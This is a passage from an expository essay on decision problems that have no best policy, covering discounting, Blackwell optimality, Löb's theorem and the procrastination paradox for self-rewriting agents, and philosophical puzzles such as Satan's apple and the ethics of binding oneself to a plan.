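*Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional* (Gimbert and Kelmendi, 2014) proves that such policies exist in a large class of games with finitely many states and actions. The payoff must stay the same if we delete any finite beginning of the history, as it does for long-run averages. The agent starts with a plan within ε of optimal and keeps to it until the rest of the plan is worth more than 2ε less than what the agent could still achieve. It then starts again, as if the game had just begun.

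They prove that the agent restarts only finitely often, with probability 1, so it eventually keeps to one plan. The argument is easiest to see without an opponent. The original plan is within ε of optimal, so it has at most an even chance of ever falling 2ε short. Otherwise, an agent that switched to a better plan at that point would gain more than ε on average. The same bound holds after each restart, so the chance of ten restarts is less than 1 in 1,000.

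The theorem doesn't cover the button example, where the payoff depends on when the agent presses, but the same rule works there. The plan to press at step 101 never falls short by enough to trigger a restart, so the agent carries it out.

### Discounting as an approximation

Another way to get a near-optimal policy is to discount slightly and then find the optimal policy for the discounted problem. Waiting at step t and pressing at the next step is better than pressing at once if

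γ(1 - 1/(t + 1)) > 1 - 1/t,

which simplifies to t < 1/√(1 - γ). The agent should therefore wait until step 1/√(1 - γ), rounded up. If this is a whole number, the next step is equally good, which explains the tie between steps 10 and 11 for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.9999, steps 100 and 101 tie.

| Press at step | Optimal for discount factors | Undiscounted shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
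| 3 | 0.75 to 0.8889 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.98765 to 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.99 to 0.99174 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.999898 to 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.9999 to 0.999902 | 0.0099 |

The undiscounted shortfall is about √(1 - γ) in the button example, so making it ten times smaller requires making 1 - γ a hundred times smaller. This relationship changes with the payoffs. Gimbert and Kelmendi mention a similar problem in which acting at step n gives a payoff of 1 - 1/2^n. With γ = 0.9999, the agent acts at step 13 and falls only 0.00012 short, compared with 0.01 in the button example. To choose a discount factor that meets a given margin, a designer has to know how quickly the payoffs improve.

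The designer can't avoid this choice by letting γ approach 1. As γ approaches 1, the best step at which to press gets later without limit, and the discounted-optimal policies converge to never pressing. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) warns that the limit policy can perform very poorly, so γ has to be fixed in advance, though he asks "but how?"

He adds that the agent can't consistently adjust γ as it goes along. In the button example, suppose the agent uses γ = 1 - 1/(t + 1)² at step t. Then 1/√(1 - γ) equals t + 1, which is always greater than t, so the agent waits forever even though it discounts at every step.

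### Blackwell optimality

Each step in the table is optimal only for a narrow range of discount factors, so no single policy is optimal for every γ close to 1. Such a policy would be called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* outlines the proof. In a finite MDP, the discounted values of a stationary policy solve a set of linear equations, one for each state, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. In any state, the values of two policies are therefore either equal at every discount factor or equal at only finitely many. Since there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this range is optimal at all of them.

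In the earlier choice between a gamble that succeeds half the time and a slow route that succeeds with probability p at each step, the two have equal value when 1 - γ = p/(1 - p). The slow route is better for every larger γ, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the result as dividing the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy. The button example has infinitely many segments, one for each step from 2 onwards, so it has no last segment.

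Even in a finite MDP, the last segment can be very short. In the example above, it shrinks to nothing as p approaches 0, even though the number of states stays fixed. The bounds in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) therefore depend on the sizes of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities, as well as the number of states. The paper also cites examples with n states in which 1/(1 - γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a million for 60 states.

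Even with finitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist if the agent judges its policies by the worst case over a range of possible transition probabilities. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. The choice between them matters little, though, because both actions have the best possible long-run average.

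There may also be no Blackwell-optimal policy if the agent can't observe its state. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille give an example in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*. At each step, an agent can either travel, which reaches its destination with probability 1/2, or collect, which pays 1 if it has arrived and 0 otherwise. It never learns whether it has arrived or what it has earned. Seven steps of travel leave less than a 0.01 chance that it hasn't arrived, and ten leave less than 0.001. An agent that stops travelling for good would do better in the long run with one more step of travel, but an agent that always travels earns nothing.

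Here the agent can avoid choosing a margin. If it travels only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it is certain to arrive eventually, and its average reward tends to 1. This policy comes within any margin of optimal once γ is close enough to 1, though it isn't exactly optimal for those discount factors. In the button example, the agent can't combine waiting and collecting because it gets only one reward.

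Rosenberg and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP with partial observation, and for every margin epsilon, a single policy is within epsilon of optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. The button example also has this property. Pressing at step 101 is within 0.01 of optimal for every discount factor of at least 0.9996, so an agent that has chosen a margin doesn't also need to choose a discount factor.

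With infinitely many states, there may be no single policy that is near-optimal for every discount factor γ close to 1. In Ross's example, an agent can wait until state n and then collect 1 per step for n steps. If it knows it has 199 steps, it can wait for 99 and collect for 100, for an average of just over 1/2. If it discounts instead, with weights that add up to 1, its best plan is worth about 1/4 for any γ close to 1. But for any fixed policy, even a randomised one, the average goes to 0 as the lifetime grows, and the discounted value goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Every policy therefore falls more than 0.2 short of optimal when γ is close enough to 1.

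Renault (2008), in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*, gives conditions that rule out such cases. Under these conditions, for every margin, some policy is within that margin of optimal for all sufficiently long lifetimes, so the agent doesn't have to know its lifetime. Renault shows that there are then also policies that are near-optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

### The risk of losing the opportunity

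A discount factor can also describe a risk. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of a robot that breaks down at each step with probability 1 - γ. Its expected total undiscounted reward equals the discounted reward of a robot that never breaks down.

Suppose the button has a 1% chance of breaking after each wait, and a broken button gives a payoff of 0. Pressing at step t is then worth 0.99^(t-1) × (1 - 1/t), exactly as with a discount factor of 0.99. The best steps are again 10 and 11, with an expected payoff of 0.822, so the agent has an optimal policy even though it doesn't discount. Lattimore and Hutter mention the view that explicit discounting is unnecessary because the environment can include any risk that comes with delay.

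The problem can return if the risk falls over time. Waiting at step t is worthwhile if the risk of losing the button before the next step is below 1/t². If that risk is 1/(t + 1)², waiting is always worthwhile. The button then survives until step t with probability (t + 1)/(2t), so pressing at step t is worth

(t + 1)/(2t) × (1 - 1/t) = ½(1 - 1/t²).

The optimal value is now 1/2, and again no policy reaches it. A risk that falls more slowly, such as 1/(t + 1), makes pressing at step 2 optimal.

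A falling risk can arise because the agent doesn't know how reliable the button is. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the button never breaking. Otherwise, the button has a fixed chance of breaking after each wait, and the agent considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The longer the button lasts, the more confident the agent becomes that it is reliable. Pressing at step t is worth (p + (1 - p)/t) × (1 - 1/t).

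| Probability that the button never breaks | Best step to press | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.417 |
| 0.49 | 51 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 or more | none | below p |

At p = 0.5, the payoffs are the same as with a risk of 1/(t + 1)². The agent therefore has an optimal policy only if it thinks the button is more likely than not to be breakable. Raising p from 0.49 to 0.5 removes the optimal policy but hardly changes what the agent can achieve.

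### Choosing a threshold

A satisficing agent accepts the first option that is good enough. If it presses as soon as the payoff reaches 0.99, it presses at step 100. This rule prevents drift because it applies to pressing now rather than to a plan to press later.

But a threshold that works well for one problem can work badly for another. With a 1% risk of breakage at each wait, an agent that waits for a payoff of 0.99 can expect only 0.366, less than half of what it could get. If the payoffs were 2% lower, they would never reach 0.99, and the agent would wait forever. The agent can avoid these failures by using a margin below the optimal value, but it has to know the optimal value to do so.

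How long a given margin makes the agent wait also depends on the scale of the utility function. Multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change the agent's preferences, but with a margin of 0.01 the agent must then wait until after step 10,000 instead of step 100. A margin set as a percentage of the optimal value, as in the theorem by Ornstein that Peerzada (2024) discusses in *On the Existence of Stationary Optimal Policies*, doesn't depend on the scale, but it does depend on the zero point. If we add 9 to every payoff, the optimal value is 10, and an agent that accepts a 1% shortfall can press at step 11.

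We can remove both kinds of dependence by expressing the margin as a share of the difference between the worst value and the optimal value. The agent still has to choose the share, and a smaller share always gives a higher payoff. Moving from 1% to 0.1% raises the payoff by about 0.009 and adds 900 steps of waiting. The goal includes no penalty for waiting, though a designer might reasonably think the extra payoff isn't worth 900 steps. If the designer added a fixed penalty for each step, the agent would have an optimal policy and wouldn't need a threshold.

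## Agents that leave the task to their successors

Agents can also wait forever when waiting brings no reward and an optimal policy exists. Suppose that a new agent appears at each step 1, 2, 3, ... and can either press a button or leave it to later agents. All of them get utility 1 if any agent ever presses, and 0 otherwise. Pressing at any step is optimal, because the goal has no deadline and no bonus for delay. Yet agents that reason about one another in a natural way may never press.

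Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) wrote up this problem in *The Procrastination Paradox* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was studying AI systems that rewrite their own programs. In that setting, the next agent is the new version of the same system.

### The argument

Each agent follows the same rule: press, unless you can prove that a later agent will. This looks safe, because an agent leaves the button alone only if it has a proof that another agent will deal with it. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) goes through what the agent at step n can work out:

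1. The next agent either presses the button or leaves it.
2. If it leaves it, it has proved that a later agent will press.
3. Whatever the next agent proves is true.
4. So in either case, some agent after step n will press.

The agent at step n has its proof, so it does not press the button. Every other agent can reason the same way, so no agent presses and they all get 0.

If the first agent proves only true statements, then it either presses the button or has a correct proof that a later agent will. The button can therefore stay unpressed forever only if the agents prove something false. They do so because of the trust in line 3, not because of the rule itself.

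### Löb's theorem

To make the argument exact, we need to specify the theory the agents use to prove things. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them by logic. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, can also express statements about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. Soundness implies consistency, but not the other way around.

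Suppose first that all the agents use the same theory T, which includes PA. Line 3 then requires T to prove "if T proves S, then S" for every statement S. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this for some S, it also proves S. T would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Adding "not S" to T as an axiom gives a larger theory, which proves that T doesn't prove S. This is equivalent to the larger theory being consistent, so the larger theory proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. "Not S" therefore contradicts T, which means T proves S.

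### A chain of theories

The agents can get around Löb's theorem by using different theories. Let the agent at step n use a theory T_n that includes PA and proves "if T_(n+1) proves S, then S" for every sentence S. This way, no theory has to prove its own soundness, only that of the next one. Marcello Herreshoff found an infinite chain of consistent theories with this property.

Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong then proved the theorem that Yudkowsky wrote up. It applies to every such chain that arithmetic can describe, including any chain that a program can list, and it shows that all the theories in the chain have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which all its axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary whole numbers. Nonstandard models also contain extra "numbers" that are larger than all of these. Every theory in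 the chain therefore proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

The proof is the button argument. Let P(n), read as "agent n presses", be the statement that T_n does not prove "P(m) for some m > n". Gödel's methods allow a statement to refer to itself in this way. By lines 1 to 4, each T_n proves that some later agent presses, so P(n) is false for every ordinary number n. Therefore no agent presses, and each T_n has proved a false statement.

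T_n can nevertheless be consistent. For each ordinary step, it can prove that the agent at that step doesn't press, by checking that agent's proof. It also proves that some later agent presses. To derive a contradiction, we would have to rule out every later step, but a proof is finite and can rule out only finitely many steps one by one.

In the models of T_n, an agent presses at a nonstandard step, which comes after every ordinary step (1, 2, 3 and so on). So a proof in T_n that an agent presses "eventually" doesn't guarantee a press at any step the agents will reach.

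*Nonstandard Models of Arithmetic 27* (2023) gives a simpler example of the same effect. PA can't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" doesn't create a contradiction. Every model of the resulting theory contains a "proof" of a contradiction from PA, but its code is a nonstandard number, so nobody could write it down.

### How much trust is possible

Agents can form an endless chain of sound theories if each trusts the next less, proving only that its theory is consistent. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) defines T_n as PA plus the axiom that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), then T_(n+1) is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound, and each T_n proves T_(n+1) consistent because it can prove that the particular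 number n does not code such a proof.

An agent that knows the next theory, T_(n+1), is consistent can trust it about safety goals, which require that something never happens. Suppose T_(n+1) proves that a disaster never happens, but the disaster happens at step 900. If a program can compute the state of the world at each step, T_(n+1) can also prove that the disaster happens at step 900, so it is inconsistent. Eventuality goals differ for the same reason as before. No single step refutes a false proof that an agent will eventually press, so the proof needn't lead to a contradiction.

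Logicians have since worked out more exactly how much trust an endless chain allows. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) call a theory n-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of a complexity set by n. A 1-consistent theory proves no false statement of the form "there is an x with property A", where a program can check whether x has property A. A 2-consistent theory also proves no false statement of the form "there is an x that has relation R to every y", where a program can check whether R holds between any given x and y.

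| What each theory proves about the next | Is an endless chain possible? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | yes, with sound theories |
| It is 1-consistent | yes, with 1-consistent theories |
| It is 2-consistent | not with 2-consistent theories |
| It is sound | yes, but only with unsound theories |

These answers apply to chains that a program can list. Łełyk and Walsh credit the first result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, and the third to Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh.

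The button argument shows why the limit lies between 1-consistency and 2-consistency. An agent presses if no proof of any length shows that a later agent will. "Some later agent presses" therefore means that there is a later agent for which every possible proof fails to show that an agent after it presses. This is a statement of the second form. If each theory proves the next one 2-consistent, lines 1 to 4 still follow, and each theory proves a false statement of this form, so none of them is 2-consistent.

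Now suppose that each agent searches for a proof only for a set time, and presses if it hasn't found one. A program can then check whether a given agent presses, so "some later agent presses" is a statement of the first form. In a chain of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next one 1-consistent, every agent's theory still proves that a later agent will press, and because the theory is 1-consistent, this must now be true. Some agent must therefore run out of time before finding the proof, and press.

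### Too much trust or too little

An AI system that approves changes to itself needs some trust in its future versions. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study an agent with a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the suggested action is at least as good as the default.

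This design seems safe because the agent departs from its default only when it has a proof that it loses nothing. A problem arises when the agent considers handing over to a successor with the same design. To approve the handover by the same reasoning, it must prove that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from proving this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

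In the button problem, the default is to press, and the alternative is to hand over to an identical agent. If the agent's theory includes an axiom that its own proofs are correct, the agent approves the handover, and so does every successor, so the button is never pressed. If the agent uses ZFC without this axiom, it presses, because ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that a later agent will press. If ZFC could prove this, it would also prove that every agent has the proof and so doesn't press, which is a contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares call this obstacle "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

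But the agent that uses ZFC also can't approve handovers that are obviously harmless. One way to let it trust successors more is to start with ZFC, add an axiom that ZFC is sound, then add an axiom that the resulting theory is sound, and so on. After seven additions, the agent can hand over only seven times, with each successor using a weaker theory than its predecessor. Nothing goes wrong in the button problem, where seven agents leave the button alone and the eighth, which uses plain ZFC, presses it.

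Discounting offers a better solution. If all the quantities are computable, "this action has at least as high a discounted total as the default" means that, however many steps of each we count, the highest total the action could still reach never falls below the total the default has already collected. This is a claim that something never happens, so the trust in Fallenstein's sound chain is enough for the agent to approve an endless series of rewrites. An undiscounted eventuality goal can't be translated this way.

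The dilemma also affects Gödel machines, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, such a machine can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. With an inconsistent theory, it could approve any action, including the best one. The machine therefore can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself unchanged.

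### Probabilities instead of proofs

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that replaces proofs with probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system has almost the same flaw.

The flaw is easiest to see in a version with the reflective oracles mentioned earlier, which can answer questions about programs that consult them. Let a_n be the probability that agent n presses, and let b_n be the oracle's probability that agent n or some later agent presses. Agent n must press if b_(n+1) is below 1, and may do either if it equals 1. The oracle's answers must also fit together:

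b_n = 1 - (1 - a_n)(1 - b_(n+1)).

It follows that b_n is 1 for every n. If some b_n were below 1, b_(n+1) would be too, because b_(n+1) is never larger than b_n. Agent n would then have to press, which would make b_n equal to 1 and contradict the assumption.

This fixes the oracle's answers but not the agents' actions. In one solution, agent 1 presses. In another, every a_n is 0 and every b_n is 1, so the oracle predicts with certainty a press that never happens. This second solution satisfies all the equations because each b_n equals the next one.

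The same thing can happen when we calculate the value of "never press" in an undiscounted problem. Since waiting gives no reward, the value at each step must equal the value at the next. A value of 1 at every step satisfies this equation, as does the correct value, 0.

### Does the argument lack a base case?

A natural objection is that the agents' reasoning resembles a proof by induction without a base case. Each agent's reason to believe that the button will be pressed depends on its successor's proof, which depends on the next successor's proof, and so on without end. The problem disappears if the chain of successors is well-founded, meaning that it must end. For example, if the agents know that there will be exactly 1,000 of them, the last one presses the button because it has no successor. The other 999 can prove this and correctly leave the button alone.

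Logicians use well-founded orders for a similar purpose. *Self-referential theories* (2020) uses one to construct families of true theories that refer to one another.

The objection is right about the fault, but the agents' conclusion does follow from their axioms. To avoid the fault, a designer has to either weaken the axioms that express trust or limit the number of successors. The first agent could set a limit by choosing a number N and having its successors count down from it. But if each rewrite improves the system a little, a larger N is always better, so the agent again has no best choice.

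The chain can be endless even if every agent in it proves that it ends. Łełyk and Walsh describe a chain by Albert Visser in which each theory proves the next one's theorems true. By definition, the trust stops at the first number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, there is no such number and the chain is endless. But an argument similar to the proof of Löb's theorem shows that every theory in the chain proves ZF inconsistent, and so proves that the chain ends. In the models of these theories, it ends at a nonstandard number.

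The paradox tests a method of reasoning. A person can see at once that leaving the button to others forever won't work, and a designer might doubt a method that lets an agent prove otherwise. Some people still find the paradox hard to take seriously because no real system will have infinitely many successors. In a finite world some agent is last, and if the others can prove that it will press the button, they lose nothing by waiting.

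### Comparison with a missing best policy

The procrastination paradox has the same jump at infinity as the button example with payoffs of 1 - 1/t. Any finite number of agents can leave the button to their successors without loss, but if all of them do so, the button is never pressed and the payoff is zero. With a deadline at step 100, the agent at that step would have to press, because no later press would count.

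But the paradox has a best policy, which is to press at step 1. Pressing gives up nothing, so this policy is both thrifty (giving up no value) and equalizing (leaving no value uncollected). No policy in the earlier example can be both.

The agents' beliefs also differ. The greedy agent in the earlier example waits because of the reward for delay, and it may know that it will never press. In the paradox, each agent waits because it falsely believes that a later one will press, and would press if it knew the truth. Sound reasoning therefore guarantees a press in the paradox, but it can't produce a best policy in the earlier example.

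The paradox also depends on how the agents break ties. An agent that believes a successor will press the button expects utility 1 whether or not it presses, and its rule is not to press in that case. If agents instead pressed whenever the two options were equal, the first agent would press immediately, whatever it believed about its successors. With payoffs of 1 - 1/t, no tie arises, because an agent that expects a later press also expects a higher payoff from it.

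## What rationality asks when no option is best

Under standard decision theory, an agent should choose an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of every other option. In the button example, no such option exists. Philosophers have discussed such cases since the 1980s, usually as short puzzles. In some, the agent chooses once from an endless series of better and better options. In others, it faces an endless series of choices and is ruined by making choices that each look right.

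### Wine, the devil and a trust fund

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter wine, which keeps improving forever. The puzzle, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), is when to drink it. If the wine's quality on day t is 1 - 1/t, the puzzle is the same as the button example. If its quality has no upper limit, the puzzle is harder because no day comes close to the optimal value.

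In Edward Gracely's devil's offer (1988), a woman in hell may play a game once for a place in heaven. If she loses, she stays in hell forever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, and 1 - 1/(n + 1) on day n, which is the payoff for pressing the button at step n + 1. Cliff Landesman (1995) described a similar problem for a charitable trust. If its fund grows fast enough, the trustees can always do more good by spending it a year later, but if they never spend it, it does no good.

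In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) mention these puzzles as relatives of one they call Trumped. Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal: if he spends a day in Hell, he'll get two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. At the end of each day in Hell, God offers the same deal again and postpones all the days in Heaven Donald has earned until he stops accepting. Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell -1 and a day in Purgatory 0. Accepting n deals and then stopping is worth 2n - n = n. Since each deal adds 1 to the total, Donald accepts every one and so spends eternity in Hell.

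If Donald had to choose the number of deals in advance, any finite number would be better than zero, but no finite number would be best. But he decides one deal at a time, and Arntzenius and colleagues point out that he ignores what he will do later. They add that the story leaves out what happens if he refuses.

Suppose a refusal ends the offers for good, and Donald tries to predict his own choices. If he expects to refuse some later offer, he should accept this one, because he will have earned more by the time he stops. If he expects to accept every later offer, he should refuse now, because accepting would mean Hell forever. So he should refuse an offer if and only if he would accept every later one.

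No pattern of choices fits this rule. If Donald would never refuse, he should refuse every offer. If he would refuse the tenth offer, the rule requires him to accept every later one. But then he should refuse the eleventh, because he would refuse none after that. Tossing a coin doesn't help. If there is any chance that he never stops, accepting is infinitely bad, and if there is no such chance, accepting is always better. So he can't both predict his choices correctly and make the best choice at every offer.

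### Satan's apple as a single choice

In another puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numerical values to the puzzle's outcomes. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each piece has a value equal to its fraction of the apple, and expulsion has a value of −10.

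| Pieces Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| the first | 0.5 |
| the first 10 | 0.999 |
| the first 20 | 0.999999 |
| all | -9 |
| all except the first | -9.5 |

The optimal value is 1, and no choice reaches it. As Eve takes more pieces in order, her choices converge to taking them all, where her utility drops to -9.

Satan argues that she should take every piece. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off with piece 1 than without it. If she takes finitely many others, piece 1 gives her more apple at no risk. If she takes infinitely many others, she is expelled anyway and might as well have it. The same is true of every other piece.

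This kind of argument works when there are finitely many options. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine someone choosing an outfit. Her green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else she might wear. She has finitely many outfits, so some outfit must be best, and it must include the green trousers because swapping them into any other outfit would improve it. This reasoning depends on there being a best outfit. Eve has no best set of pieces, so she needn't take them all, even though taking each piece is better than leaving it.

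Arntzenius and colleagues say there is no single answer to how many pieces to take. If utility has an upper limit, they can offer vague advice, such as to take some very large finite number. If it has no limit, as when God lets someone choose how many years to live and every extra year is worth the same, even this advice would require an arbitrary threshold. They would then say only that asking for two years is better than asking for one, three is better than two, and so on.

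### The same apple, one piece at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the pieces one after another, each in half the time of the last, so that Eve has made all her choices after two minutes. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a course of action, and on how she thinks each choice affects later ones.

If she can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. As in the single choice, no plan is best, but many are good. Suppose instead that she can't bind herself, and is sure that she would take all the rest if she took piece 1 and refuse all the rest if she refused it. Then she should refuse piece 1.

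The hard case is when Eve is sure her present choice won't affect her later ones. She should take piece 1, since she gains half an apple whatever happens later. By the same reasoning, she should take every piece. She can announce that she will stop after a million, but when she gets there, taking one more is still better than refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled.

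To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others. Whatever they decide, Eve gets more apple if he says yes, so he should say yes, and so should everyone else. None of them makes a mistake, but together they get her expelled. (This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for. If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, his refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, which gives him a reason to refuse.)

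Arntzenius and colleagues therefore don't blame Eve's reasoning, writing that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". They reject the idea that a series of individually rational choices can be irrational, because an agent only ever faces one choice at a time. They do fault an agent that could have bound itself and didn't.

They apply the same standard to Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so he is indifferent each time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. Unlike Eve, he has a best plan, since saying "1" every time guarantees the prize. If he could have adopted this plan at the start, and so made winning more likely, he was irrational not to. If he couldn't, he made no mistake.

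Binding also has to be extremely reliable. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even a tiny, independent chance of lapsing at each piece is enough to ruin Eve. If she has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each piece despite her commitment, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. She is safe only if the chances shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, as in the earlier example of repeated risks of disaster.

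### Should inability to bind count as an excuse?

Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves.

He first distinguishes two meanings of binding. It could give the agent extra options, each leading directly to the result of some course of action, or it could give the agent the willpower to carry out any plan it makes. The extra options help an agent that follows standard decision theory, but willpower alone doesn't. Under that theory, Eve should take the next piece when it is offered, so she is no longer following the theory if she sticks to a plan to refuse it.

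Meacham then shows that the principle would affect other debates. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which always contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change their contents. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, and its followers usually end up with $1 million instead of $1,000. They use this difference to argue against causal decision theory.

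One reply is that followers of evidential decision theory do worse in other cases. Suppose someone bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win each game with probability 0.9. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. An evidential bettor always bets on the Red Sox, because she wins more if the prediction is a win and loses less if it is a loss. She expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal bettor ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

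The Binding Principle undermines this reply. An evidential bettor who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any announcement, so her losses would no longer count against her theory. But binding doesn't help a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before she was born. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, but the principle they use to defend standard decision theory strengthens the case for its evidential version.

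The Binding Principle helps defend causal decision theory in another debate. A man halfway between Aleppo and Damascus knows that Death has predicted which city he will go to and is waiting there. Each city is an hour away, and he has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. As he walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. He wastes four hours, though he could have foreseen it. If he could bind himself, he would walk straight to one of the cities, so under the Binding Principle the wasted hours don't count against the theory.

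Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent the ability to bind itself changes the decision problem. A good result for an Eve who can bind herself doesn't excuse a theory's bad result for an Eve who can't. He accepts the weaker principle that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding, but some theories can avoid this one.

Meacham's example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the start, whether or not it can do so. The agent evaluates complete strategies using its initial beliefs and utilities, then takes the action that the best strategy recommends now. Eve has no best strategy, so Meacham also needs a rule for such cases. He allows any option within a very small margin of the optimal value or, if there is no upper limit, any option above a very high threshold. With a margin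 of one in a million, Eve may choose any strategy that takes at least the first 20 pieces and then stops.

This permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. For every piece, some permitted strategy includes taking it, so if she consults the theory afresh each time, she can take every piece without breaking its rules. The same drift can undo near-optimal planning. Meacham notes that, unlike his rules, theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can require an agent to stop if it has already planned to.

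### Improving in a circle

An agent with cyclic preferences prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It would pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and would end up with A again, but with less money. Philosophers call this a money pump and often use it to argue that such preferences are irrational.

A money pump with infinitely many steps works on Eve, even though her preferences come from a single scale of utility and so aren't cyclic. Suppose she starts with a contract to take every piece, worth -9. She would pay to swap it for a contract to take only the first piece, worth 0.5, then for the first two, the first three, and so on. If each swap costs half of what she gains from it, the first costs 4.75, the second 1/8, the third 1/16, and all of them together cost 5. If each swap takes half as long as the one before, she soon completes them all. Her contract then covers every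 piece, as it did at the start, and she has 5 less.

Preferences are called transfinitely intransitive when an option A is worse than A_1, which is worse than A_2, and so on forever, but the sequence A_1, A_2, ... converges to A. In the button example, A is "never press" and the sequence consists of later and later presses.

An upper semicontinuous utility function rules this out, because the utility of A would have to be at least the limit of the rising utilities, and therefore higher than itself. A sharper result holds if the utilities of nearby options approach a limit around every option. Preferences are then transfinitely intransitive exactly when some option has a utility below the limit around it, and some options arbitrarily close to it also have utilities below that same limit.

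"Never press" meets both conditions in the button example. With the earlier goal "press at some point", pressing at any time is worth exactly 1, so the second condition fails. The result doesn't cover Satan's apple, where there is no such limit, because two sets of pieces can share any number of choices and still differ in utility by about 10 if one is finite and the other infinite.

If the policies form a compact set, each has a finite value, and none is optimal, then the agent's preferences over policies are transfinitely intransitive. By compactness, some sequence of policies whose values rise towards the optimal value converges to a policy. Since no policy is optimal, this limit falls short of the optimal value, so the later policies in the sequence are better than it. The converse is false, because the earlier example with a second button has an optimal policy, yet preferences among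 the options that use the first button are still transfinitely intransitive.

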